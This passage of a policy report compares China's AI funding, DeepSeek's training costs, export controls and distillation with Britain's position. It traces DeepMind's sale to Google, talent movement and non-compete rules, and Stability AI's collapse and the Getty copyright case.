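ByteDance and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, can pay for AI with profits from their other businesses, and this spending does not count as private investment. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned capital spending of 160 billion yuan, about $23 billion, for 2026. One year of either plan exceeds the $12.4 billion of private investment recorded for China in 2025. Some of the money will pay for ordinary cloud services. American companies also have much larger internal budgets, and China still spends far less than the United States. But another country could not expect to repeat China's results by investing only $12.4 billion a year.

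Private investment figures also exclude money raised on the stock market. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, valued at $7 billion. By July it was worth $65 billion, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Few companies with that much revenue could pay for a leading model out of sales, but a company valued so highly can raise the money by selling new shares.

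The state's contribution is harder to measure. Lynch reports that government guidance funds, which invest for profit and to advance official priorities, put about $912 billion into Chinese companies between 2000 and 2023. That is roughly $38 billion a year across all industries. The share that went to AI is unknown, so the funds' investment cannot simply be added to the AI total.

The home market has helped less than its size suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, so local developers compete there mainly with one another. But there are many of them: Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a changing cast of dozens in China. Prices are low as a result, and many developers give their model weights away. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, gives these estimates of annualised AI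 revenue:

| Developer | Country | Annualised revenue, 2026 ($bn) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 65 |
| OpenAI | United States | 40 |
| ByteDance | China | 4.0 |
| Alibaba | China | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | China | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | China | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1.0 |
| MiniMax | China | 0.8 |

The six Chinese companies together earn $11 billion, about a tenth of what the two American ones earn. Unlike Anthropic, which has begun to finance frontier development from sales, they cannot yet do so, and therefore rely more on parent companies and shareholders willing to wait for returns.

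China also trains its own engineers. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford found that more than half of the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. Electricity is not scarce either. The Next Web reports that China's spare generating capacity has never fallen below 80%, twice the necessary level.

### DeepSeek's backer, costs and methods

Liang Wenfeng founded both DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, and the quantitative hedge fund it grew out of, High-Flyer. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before American export limits took effect in 2022, and it financed DeepSeek from 2023 without venture capital. The funding for the models that made DeepSeek famous was therefore not counted in China's recorded private investment. Liang told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been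 money.

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model, with a technical report that estimated the cost of training it. The estimate assumes that renting one Nvidia H800 chip costs $2 an hour.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.33 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.24 million |
| Final training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
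| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.58 million |

The technical report excludes earlier research and trial runs from this total, which also leaves out salaries and the price of the hardware. Many people nevertheless took it for the cost of creating DeepSeek's technology, and the resulting panic helped to wipe about $1 trillion off American technology shares in early 2025. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $60 million to buy at $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had invested more than $500 million in AI chips. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1, its reasoning model, at $294,000, but R1's training started from the finished V3.

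V3 was still remarkably cheap to train. The main reason is a design called a mixture of experts, which divides much of the model into many small networks and sends each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. A common approximation for training compute is

6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

DeepSeek's V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens and, unlike V3, uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token. By the same method, it needed 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than eleven times as much. V3 did as well as Llama or better on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

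DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which saves memory and lets the chips work faster. It made inference cheaper by compressing the record that a model keeps of earlier text while it writes. DeepSeek had introduced this method in its previous model, V2, and reported that it cut the size of the record by 93% compared with one of its older models. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, so DeepSeek's engineers scheduled the work to keep the chips calculating while data moved between them.

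Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that V3 roughly continued an existing trend. He wrote that training costs for a given level of performance were already falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls, but the comparison is fair because a follower benefits from what the industry has learned in the meantime. DeepSeek's advantage in running costs was moderate by 2026. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than an American model of similar ability, and was cheaper on five tests out of seven.

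DeepSeek shows that in early 2025 a developer could get within a year of the frontier for hundreds of millions of dollars. That is about a hundred times the famous figure but a small fraction of what OpenAI spends. The cost has probably risen since, because followers have to match models that keep getting more expensive to develop.

### Limits on chip imports

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, and a year later the United States banned sales of that chip too. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, but on 16 November 2026 the American government announced further restrictions.

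The controls have made chips scarce in China without cutting off the supply. Only about a tenth of the AI computing capacity added worldwide since 2022 went there. Some chips also arrive by unofficial routes. Stewart reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in the fifteen months to June 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The prices matched those of AI servers. This is consistent with smuggling but does not prove it.

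Chinese developers can also use chips in other countries. The White House stated that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* presents the model as a triumph despite export controls. If the White House is right, Moonshot got around the controls rather than managing without the banned chips.

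It is hard to tell how much of the six-month lag the controls explain, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. The chip shortage gave DeepSeek a reason to economise, but its methods are now available to everyone, including American developers with far more chips. 祁 expects the shortage to hurt more as training changes. Models that act as agents learn by attempting tasks repeatedly in simulated software environments, which takes a lot of computing power even if the original model was cheap to train.

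### The distillation dispute

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In one Chinese project from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve an Alibaba model. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes this and similar cases. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to a company short of chips because it pays for a difficult answer once and can then use it repeatedly in training.

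In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Anthropic had said in February that teams linked to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The companies have not confirmed all the details of Anthropic's findings.

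Chinese officials had already replied to similar complaints at talks in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use for building competing models. An American official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

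The evidence fits the second view better. V3's low training cost came largely from its design, which DeepSeek could not have copied from another model's answers. In February, Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and only some 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet MiniMax does not have China's best model. (Anthropic counted only the exchanges it detected, and a few well-chosen examples can be more useful than millions of ordinary ones.) Distillation can still explain why Chinese developers follow so closely, since each new American model gives them better answers to train on.

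American companies are now working to block distillation, and they use their best models to speed up their own research. 祁 worries that the lag could therefore become a lasting difference in research speed, but writes that there is not yet enough evidence that this has happened.

### What Britain has and lacks

Britain has the researchers, and easier access to American chips and cloud services than China has. British engineers can read DeepSeek's papers and use its published models. Funding at DeepSeek's scale is also within reach. The venture capital that British AI companies raised in the first half of 2026 was many times the estimated cost of DeepSeek's chips in early 2025.

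No British-owned technology company has profits like those of Alibaba or ByteDance to spend on models, and the British state has no investment funds on the Chinese scale. A British developer would also have to compete with ChatGPT and Claude at home from its first day. Distillation would be riskier for a British developer than for a Chinese one, because an American supplier could sue more easily in a British court than in a Chinese one.

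Britain has the kind of investor that created DeepSeek. XTX Markets, a London firm, trades by computer as High-Flyer does. Its research cluster has more than 25,000 graphics chips, over twice as many as High-Flyer had bought by 2022. XTX uses them to forecast market prices.

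## DeepMind: a frontier laboratory in London owned by Google

DeepMind was an independent London company for a little over three years. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in 2010 to build AI that could learn almost any task. Google bought it in January 2014, nearly two years before OpenAI was founded. DeepMind was probably the British company best placed to become a frontier developer while remaining independent.

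### Founding and sale

Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer, met Legg at University College London, where both did research that combined neuroscience and machine learning. Much of their early money came from abroad. Their investors included Peter Thiel's American venture firm, Founders Fund, Horizons Ventures of Hong Kong, Elon Musk, and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian who had helped create Skype.

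DeepMind had no product when Google bought it, but in December 2013 its researchers had published a program that learned to play seven Atari games from the screen and the score alone. The program beat a human expert at three of them. The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* is therefore too harsh in saying that DeepMind had not done anything of note before the purchase.

The Spectator reports that Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, of which Hassabis received $136 million. Verdict's *UK's over-dependence on Google's DeepMind harms its global AI competitiveness* gives the price as £400 million, about the same amount at the exchange rate of the time, and calls the deal Google's largest European acquisition up to then. The lowest figure in press reports was $400 million.

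Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind. According to a book review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, Hassabis turned Facebook down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also made a bid. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power, and Google agreed to leave the headquarters in London.

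British politicians hardly noticed the sale of DeepMind to Google. In *A Lost Decade?*, an essay on British AI policy for the AI Now Institute, Davies found no formal government statement on the sale and only one mention of DeepMind in Parliament that year. In 2018 the investor Ian Hogarth asked whether the government should have blocked the deal, and whether it should now buy DeepMind back.

It would have been difficult for the government to block the sale. At the time, ministers could intervene in takeovers only on narrow public-interest grounds, such as national security, and normally only if the target had a turnover above £70 million or the merger created a large market share. DeepMind had almost no turnover. A veto would also have left DeepMind without the computing power it sought from the sale. Since 2022, buyers of many British AI companies have had to notify the government first.

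### What Google's money paid for

DeepMind's accounts at Companies House, the British company register, give an idea of what independence would have cost.

| £ million | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 54 | 103 | 266 | 826 |
| Profit or loss | −302 | −470 | −477 | +44 |

DeepMind's losses for 2017 to 2019 total about £1.25 billion. In the 2019 accounts, Google's group wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. An independent company would have had to raise that money from lenders or shareholders interested only in a financial return. DeepMind made a profit in 2020, but its revenue came from other companies in the group at prices set within the group, so the profit does not show that it had found outside customers.

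Staff were DeepMind's largest cost. It spent about £470 million on them in 2019, when it had roughly 1,000 employees, an average of close to half a million pounds each, including shares.

Google also supplied chips. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, ran on them, and in 2017 DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's own processors to generate practice games for its successor, AlphaZero. Few companies could have lent a research team that many. Britain's public computers were no substitute. Davies reports that by 2023 the country had 1.4% of the world's computing capacity and ranked tenth, down from third in 2005.

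### From Chinchilla to Gemini

DeepMind was at the frontier of language models before ChatGPT. In March 2022 its researchers, led by Jordan Hoffmann, published a study of how to divide a fixed amount of training compute between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and fitted the prediction error, L, to this formula, in which N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens:

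L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the error that no model can avoid, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can increase N only by reducing D. The researchers found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, each roughly in proportion to the square root of compute. A developer with a hundred times the compute should therefore use about ten times the parameters and ten times the text.

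Existing models were much too large for the amount of text they were trained on. DeepMind's own Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about one token of text per parameter. The researchers used a similar amount of compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a broad test of knowledge, against Gopher's 60%, and was cheaper to run because it was smaller. The rest of the industry soon adopted the finding.

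But DeepMind did not turn this lead into a product. In September 2022 it described a chatbot called Sparrow but kept it as a research project. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. An independent company that needed revenue would have had a stronger reason to sell a product, although caution about safety might have held it back too.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google ended the talks in 2021. After ChatGPT's success, Google integrated the laboratory more closely into the company. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, the Californian group whose researchers had helped to invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models. Hassabis ran the combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, which released the first Gemini models that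 December.

Gemini took about two years to become a serious threat to OpenAI. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) credits the recovery partly to Google's cash, and quotes Mallaby's surprise that Google and Hassabis "counterpunched so effectively". Some of the work on Gemini took place in London and some in California, but the public record does not show the exact split.

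Authority over that work has moved from London to California. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, replaced him as head. *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) describes the change as a transfer of leadership from London. The change followed model delays and a series of prominent departures, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). The London office stayed open, but Google could move control of it without asking anyone in Britain.

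### Could DeepMind have reached the frontier alone?

OpenAI is the best evidence that DeepMind could have competed at the frontier without a parent company. OpenAI began without one in 2015, and its tax filing shows that it spent about $29 million in 2017, including $8 million on cloud computing. DeepMind lost about $390 million that year, so its accounts exaggerate the minimum cost of competing. An independent DeepMind would have hired fewer people and dropped some projects, but it might still have made the discoveries that mattered for language models, which were cheap to train at first.

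OpenAI could not keep its costs low, however. In 2019 it took $1 billion from Microsoft, which supplied most of its computing power for years afterwards. Anthropic, founded in 2021, came to rely on Amazon and Google in much the same way. An independent DeepMind would have faced the same rising costs, and no British cloud company could have provided the money and computing power that Microsoft gave OpenAI.

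The timing was also worse for DeepMind. In 2014 it had no prospect of large revenue, and investors had not yet seen what AI could do. OpenAI's first donors pledged $1 billion partly because DeepMind's success inside Google had alarmed them. Without the sale to Google, DeepMind might have had to raise large sums before the AI boom, and OpenAI might have started later or not at all.

An independent DeepMind could probably have survived, but it is unlikely to have done so on British money alone. It would most likely have been a London company with a large American shareholder that also rented chips to it. Britain would still have depended on American hardware, but the shareholder might have had no votes, as Amazon and Google have none in Anthropic, and more of the company's value would have gone to people in Britain.

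Hogarth's idea of buying DeepMind back was less realistic. DeepMind lost £947 million across 2018 and 2019. The AI Sector Deal, the government's whole programme of support for AI in 2018, was worth nearly £1 billion, including private money. Even if Google had charged nothing for the company, a nationalised DeepMind would have used up a budget of that size in about two years.

### How many researchers Britain has, and whether they stay

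Britain does not lack AI researchers. Stanford HAI uses data from Zeki, a British company that identifies leading AI authors and inventors outside China from their papers, datasets and models. The table shows Zeki's counts for 2025 alongside that year's notable models.

| Country | Leading AI authors and inventors | Share with a PhD | Net arrivals (12-month average) | Notable models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
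| United States | 220,520 | 42% | +26.0 | 50 |
| Germany | 48,520 | 26% | −2.4 | none listed |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 51% | +5.2 | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 37% | −7.1 | 1 |
| France | 18,820 | 41% | +0.1 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | 43% | −1.8 | 5 |

The number of researchers in a country is evidently a poor guide to whether anyone there trains a leading model. Britain has the highest share of PhDs among the 21 countries in the data, and nearly six times as many researchers as South Korea, yet South Korea produced five times as many notable models. Zeki's data may miss Koreans who publish little in English, but no likely error would reverse the comparison. Germany has more researchers than Britain and produced no notable models.

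Other rankings use broader definitions. Business Chief's *UK Companies Lead the Way in AI Leadership*, which covers the Tech Nation Report 2026, says Britain has 56,000 AI workers and ranks third in the world for AI talent and fourth for frontier researchers, behind the United States, China and India. The Economics Observatory notes that the government's sector study counted more than 86,000 people in AI-related jobs in 2024. Many of them sell, manage or install AI.

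Slightly more researchers arrive in Britain than leave. In Zeki's data, its net inflow is second only to that of the United States. If the average is monthly, as seems likely, the gain is about 62 people a year, or 0.2% of the total. LinkedIn data reported by StrongYes also show a net gain in 2025, of 1.04 AI professionals for every 10,000 LinkedIn members in Britain and 1.22 in the United States. A net gain in numbers can still be a loss of expertise if experienced researchers leave and recent graduates replace them.

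Universities supply many of the researchers. Chatham House's *The UK can cement its place in the global AI race* (2025) points to Oxford, Cambridge and Imperial College, and argues that AI researchers often stay in the country where they took their degree. It concludes that talent is Britain's best AI strategy. The table casts doubt on this strategy as a way to produce a frontier developer, though it may well be right for AI companies in general. Researchers who stay in Britain may also work for foreign-owned companies.

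### Foreign laboratories, pay and contracts

OpenAI opened its first office outside the United States in London in 2023, the same year Anthropic registered its British business. Facebook, now Meta, had been hiring AI researchers there for years. Some of the new jobs have little to do with training models. For example, the OpenAI vacancies that the Economics Observatory listed were for managers and for engineers in security and infrastructure.

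DeepMind's position among employers of AI researchers and engineers has weakened. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports Zeki's analysis of 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. DeepMind made 49% of these companies' hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. In 2023 it hired about twelve people for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only two. Of those who left in the last twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

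DeepMind's research and engineering staff has still grown by about 27% a year since 2022. Its number of specialists in language and multimodal models also rose. Zeki describes a net loss of this expertise because these specialists made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners, but two people joined for every one who left, so DeepMind gained about 31 specialists for every 19 it lost. Their share of the staff may have fallen.

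Money explains part of the movement. Rivals offered large pay packages, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares ahead of a stock market listing. Staff also told Nolan that the work had changed. DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing, with a six-month embargo on some sensitive papers, and moved people from open-ended science to Gemini. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research laboratory and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

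Former employees said six-month non-compete clauses were common at DeepMind and some senior researchers had one-year agreements, according to heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google pays staff during the non-compete period and called the terms standard practice. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote in 2025 that DeepMind staff contacted him every week, desperate to escape their notice periods and non-competes.

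English courts enforce non-compete clauses that protect a legitimate business interest and go no further than is reasonable. California has refused to enforce almost all of them since the nineteenth century. The difference probably affects start-ups more than large laboratories. Meta can wait a year for a researcher, but a new company may run out of money before its first employee can start work, and a founder under a non-compete may be unable to start the company. A year's absence also makes a researcher's knowledge less valuable, since even Chinese developers trail the frontier by only about six months.

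The best general evidence on non-competes comes from Michigan, which began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) compared inventors there with those in states that still did not enforce non-competes, and found that movement between employers in Michigan fell by about 8%. The effect was larger for narrow specialists, and people who train large models fit that description.

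In November 2025 the Department for Business and Trade asked for views on limiting or banning non-compete clauses. The Competition and Markets Authority's *CMA response to working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses*, published in February 2026, supported banning them for workers paid below a salary threshold and limiting their length for those paid more. DeepMind's researchers would almost certainly be above the threshold, so the effect on them would depend on the length allowed. An earlier government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 but did not legislate.

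Visas are a smaller obstacle for a frontier laboratory. The Global Talent visa lets a recognised researcher work in Britain without a job offer, and the Innovator Founder visa is for people starting a company. In 2025 a five-year Global Talent visa cost an adult almost £6,000, mostly for a health surcharge. That is a significant expense for a small firm but negligible compared with what DeepMind pays its researchers. The United States introduced a $100,000 fee for new skilled-worker visas in September 2025, which gave Britain a rare advantage.

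In Gardiner & Theobald's *AI Labour Market Survey 2025* (2025), a study for the government, 35% of responding organisations had trouble filling AI jobs, especially senior ones. Thirty-eight per cent had hired from abroad, and firms cited visa delays, high costs and security clearance as obstacles. Only 119 of the 3,940 organisations the consultancy contacted replied, and four-fifths of those had fewer than 50 employees. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the labour market as a whole, and it barely covers the market for people who can train a frontier model.

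### Did DeepMind crowd out a British developer?

Ross Taylor, a London founder who worked on Meta's Llama models, argued in June 2026 that DeepMind had greatly benefited Britain, but that treating it as a national champion had hindered an independent British developer. He also said that American firms had hired much of the relevant talent.

Several examples support the claim about hiring, starting with Taylor's own career. He co-founded Papers with Code, a website that matched research papers with their software, and its team joined Facebook in 2019. Facebook had also hired the team of Bloomsbury AI, another London start-up, in 2018. In 2014 Google bought two Oxford spin-outs, Dark Blue Labs and Vision Factory, and added their researchers, including de Freitas, to DeepMind. Hoffmann, who led the Chinchilla study, left DeepMind for Inflection AI in California and in 2024 took charge of Microsoft's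 new AI office in London.

A few hires like these can matter a lot, because people who have trained a large model are much rarer than AI researchers. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had 31 authors, and Meta's on the first Llama had 14. American companies could hire most of the people in London with that experience and hardly change the national total of 34,370.

It is harder to show that DeepMind itself held back British developers. If it had done so by absorbing the best staff, those developers should have benefited as its share of hiring shrank, but at least 60% of its recent leavers went to three other American companies. Some of its researchers would probably never have worked in London without DeepMind, so a British rival would not have hired them anyway.

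The argument about the national champion concerns government attention, and Davies gives it some support. British ministers liked to say that the country was third in the world in AI, but its share of citations in the top 100 recent papers fell from 7.2% to 1.9% when DeepMind was excluded. A government that counted DeepMind as British could easily believe that it already had a frontier developer. It is less clear whether ministers would otherwise have paid for another. In April 2023 they set aside £100 million for a taskforce to help Britain build and adopt safe foundation models, but it became a body that tests companies' models for danger. Concern about safety explains that change at least as well as satisfaction with DeepMind does.

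On the other side is DeepMind's record of producing founders. These are the best-known companies that its former staff started to build general-purpose models or similarly ambitious systems:

| Company | Founders from DeepMind | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI (2022) | Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan | California |
| Mistral AI (2023) | Arthur Mensch | Paris |
| Reflection AI (2024) | Misha Laskin, Ioannis Antonoglou | New York |
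| Ineffable Intelligence (2026) | David Silver | London |

DeepMind trained people who could start such companies, but until Silver founded his, they set up the best-known ones outside Britain. The list leaves out many smaller firms, and Mensch worked for DeepMind in Paris, so his company was not a loss to London. Mistral also counts against the simplest version of Taylor's argument. Its other two founders came from Meta's laboratory in Paris, so former employees of Google and Meta started France's leading model developer, although American employers of this kind are supposed to have prevented one in Britain.

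Silver's company raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. The UK government announced in *UK backs companies building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* that it would also invest in the company, through its Sovereign AI programme and the British Business Bank.

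## Stability AI: an independent British model developer and the law on training data

Stability AI was the best-known independent model developer in London. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge fund manager, founded it in 2019, and in August 2022 it launched Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model that generates images from text. By October, according to the company, people had downloaded the model more than 200,000 times and 1.5 million were using it through Stability's website, DreamStudio. About eighteen months later, the company could not pay its suppliers and Mostaque had left.

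### Who made Stable Diffusion

The science behind Stable Diffusion came mostly from Germany. The table follows the High Court's 2025 judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, the picture agency's copyright case against Stability.

| Contributor | Base | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Björn Ommer's research group, including Robin Rombach | Universities of Munich and Heidelberg | The method, the code and earlier trained versions |
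| Runway, a start-up | New York | Patrick Esser, who worked on the paper that introduced the method |
| LAION, a non-profit | Hamburg | A list of 5.85 billion web addresses of images, with captions |
| Stability AI | London | Computing power, rented from Amazon outside Britain |

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until the picture fits the description. The German group's method, latent diffusion, does this work on a compressed version of the picture. In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each becomes a grid of 64 × 64 points with four values each:

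512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384

The model handles 48 times fewer numbers as a result, so it could run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

Ommer's group had already published a working model when Mostaque let Rombach and a colleague use Stability's Amazon cluster. With more computing power and more pictures, they trained a much better one. Training took 150,000 hours of chip time, according to the model's documentation, which Mostaque valued at about $600,000. Stability's contribution was cheap, but a university group would have struggled to find the money.

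Stability soon began developing its own models. It hired Rombach, who stayed in Germany, as head of research, and in November 2022 it released Stable Diffusion 2.0, trained from scratch. It also published language models, but these were small and far behind OpenAI's. Stability was therefore a frontier developer of image models, but never of general-purpose models.

### Spending, collapse and rescue

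In October 2022 Stability raised $101 million from investors led by three American firms, Coatue, Lightspeed and O'Shaughnessy Ventures, at a reported valuation of $1 billion. Forbes later reported that the company expected to spend $99 million on computing power and $54 million on wages and other costs in 2023, with revenue of $11 million. The implied loss of $142 million was more than it had raised in the 2022 round. Stability expected to spend almost $14 for each dollar it earned, compared with OpenAI's $2.60 in 2025.

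Stability fell behind on its cloud bills in the summer of 2023. A loan of just under $50 million, led by the chip maker Intel and convertible into shares, kept the company running that autumn, while Coatue pressed Mostaque to resign. In March 2024 Rombach and others who had worked on the original research left, and Mostaque resigned a few days later, saying he wanted to work on decentralised AI.

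New investors rescued the company in June 2024 with about $80 million. According to The Information, an American technology news site, suppliers also forgave about $100 million of debt and released Stability from $300 million of future commitments. Without these concessions, most of the $80 million would have paid for computing power that the company had already used.

Prem Akkaraju, who had run the film effects company Weta, took over as chief executive. In August 2026 Stability raised a further $76 million, and its new shareholders included the three largest record companies and the games publisher Electronic Arts (Dina, 2026, *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*). The company has raised $232 million under Akkaraju, excluding the 2022 round. In its announcement from Los Angeles, Stability AI (2026) described its customers as professionals in music, gaming and entertainment.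 Its website offers models for sound, images, video and 3D objects. Stability is now an application firm in this report's terms, with its own specialised models.

### What went wrong

Management made the most expensive mistakes. Stability rented a very large cluster before it had a product that could pay for it, and lent part of the capacity to academic and non-profit researchers. It then worked on images, language, music and video at once, with less money than its rivals had for just one of these. The original Stable Diffusion was a good model and cost well under $1 million to train, so a more cautious company could have survived much longer on $101 million.

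Giving the model away made it harder for Stability to earn revenue. Anyone with a suitable computer could run Stable Diffusion for free, and other companies could sell access to it without sharing the proceeds. Midjourney, a San Francisco company with a closed image model and no outside investors, reportedly earned about $200 million in 2023, so people were willing to pay for AI images, but few paid Stability. Stability began charging larger businesses for commercial use of its newest models in December 2023, too late to prevent the crisis.

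But publishing weights doesn't have to ruin a company. Rombach and several colleagues founded Black Forest Labs in Germany in 2024. The company gives away some of its image models and charges for its best ones, and in December 2025 it raised $300 million at a valuation of $3.25 billion. The free release of Stable Diffusion had made its researchers famous, and they took that reputation with them when they left.

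Stability's failure had little to do with Britain. Its investors were American, much of its research team was German, and Amazon's servers would have cost a company in California about as much. Stability did lack a hyperscaler willing to trade computing power for shares. Amazon made such a deal with Anthropic in September 2023, promising to invest up to $4 billion, while Stability was behind on its own Amazon bills. Anthropic's better prospects of selling to businesses probably explain Amazon's choice better than Stability's location does.

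### British, European and American rules on training data

LAION's list contains web addresses and captions but no pictures, so a developer training a model on it has to download each picture, store it and copy it again into the chips' memory. Under British law, making such copies of a copyrighted work infringes the owner's rights unless the owner has given permission or an exception applies.

Since 2014, British copyright law has had an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A university can copy a million newspaper articles to study them, but it may not pass the copies to a company or reuse them commercially. A partnership like the one behind Stable Diffusion, in which academics trained a model on a company's servers and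 the company then sold access, would have been legally risky in Britain.

The European Union's 2019 copyright directive is more generous to companies. Its Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access copy works for data mining, including commercial mining, unless the copyright owner has opted out. Owners of material on the web must opt out in a machine-readable form. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs. The drafters intended this requirement to apply wherever a model is trained.

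American law has no specific rule on data mining, so developers rely on the defence of fair use. Courts decide this defence case by case, considering the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied, and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled for Anthropic and Meta on training with books. One of the judges warned that authors with better evidence of harm to their market might often win. Anthropic still faced a claim over keeping pirated copies, which it settled for $1.5 billion.

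Developers can lose copyright cases in America too. In September 2026 an appeal court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had infringed copyright by training on material from its competitor Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in generative AI cases almost immediately.

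The European data-mining exception does not remove all risk either. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. The court held that the lyrics were copied inside the model and that the exception did not cover those copies.

### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty sued Stability in the High Court in January 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its photographs to train Stable Diffusion. Stability accepted that it had used at least some of them. The case could have shown whether commercial training without a licence is lawful in Britain, but Getty dropped that part of the claim near the end of the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that any training took place there.

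Copyright is territorial, so a British court applies British copyright law to copies made in Britain. According to Milbank, a law firm, Stability always maintained that it trained on Amazon's cluster abroad, and its witnesses testified that nobody had downloaded the training data onto British computers. Complete Music Update, a trade publication, places the training in the United States. The judge, Joanna Smith, did not decide where the training took place because Getty had abandoned the point.

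Getty also dropped its complaint about images that the model produced, since Stability had blocked the prompts in question. Its remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or deal in infringing copies that someone else has made. The argument ran as follows:

1. British law forbids a business to import or distribute an article that it knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy".
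2. An imported article counts as an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright.
3. Making Stable Diffusion's weights in Britain would have involved unlicensed copying of Getty's photographs.
4. The weights are therefore an infringing copy, even though they do not contain the photographs.

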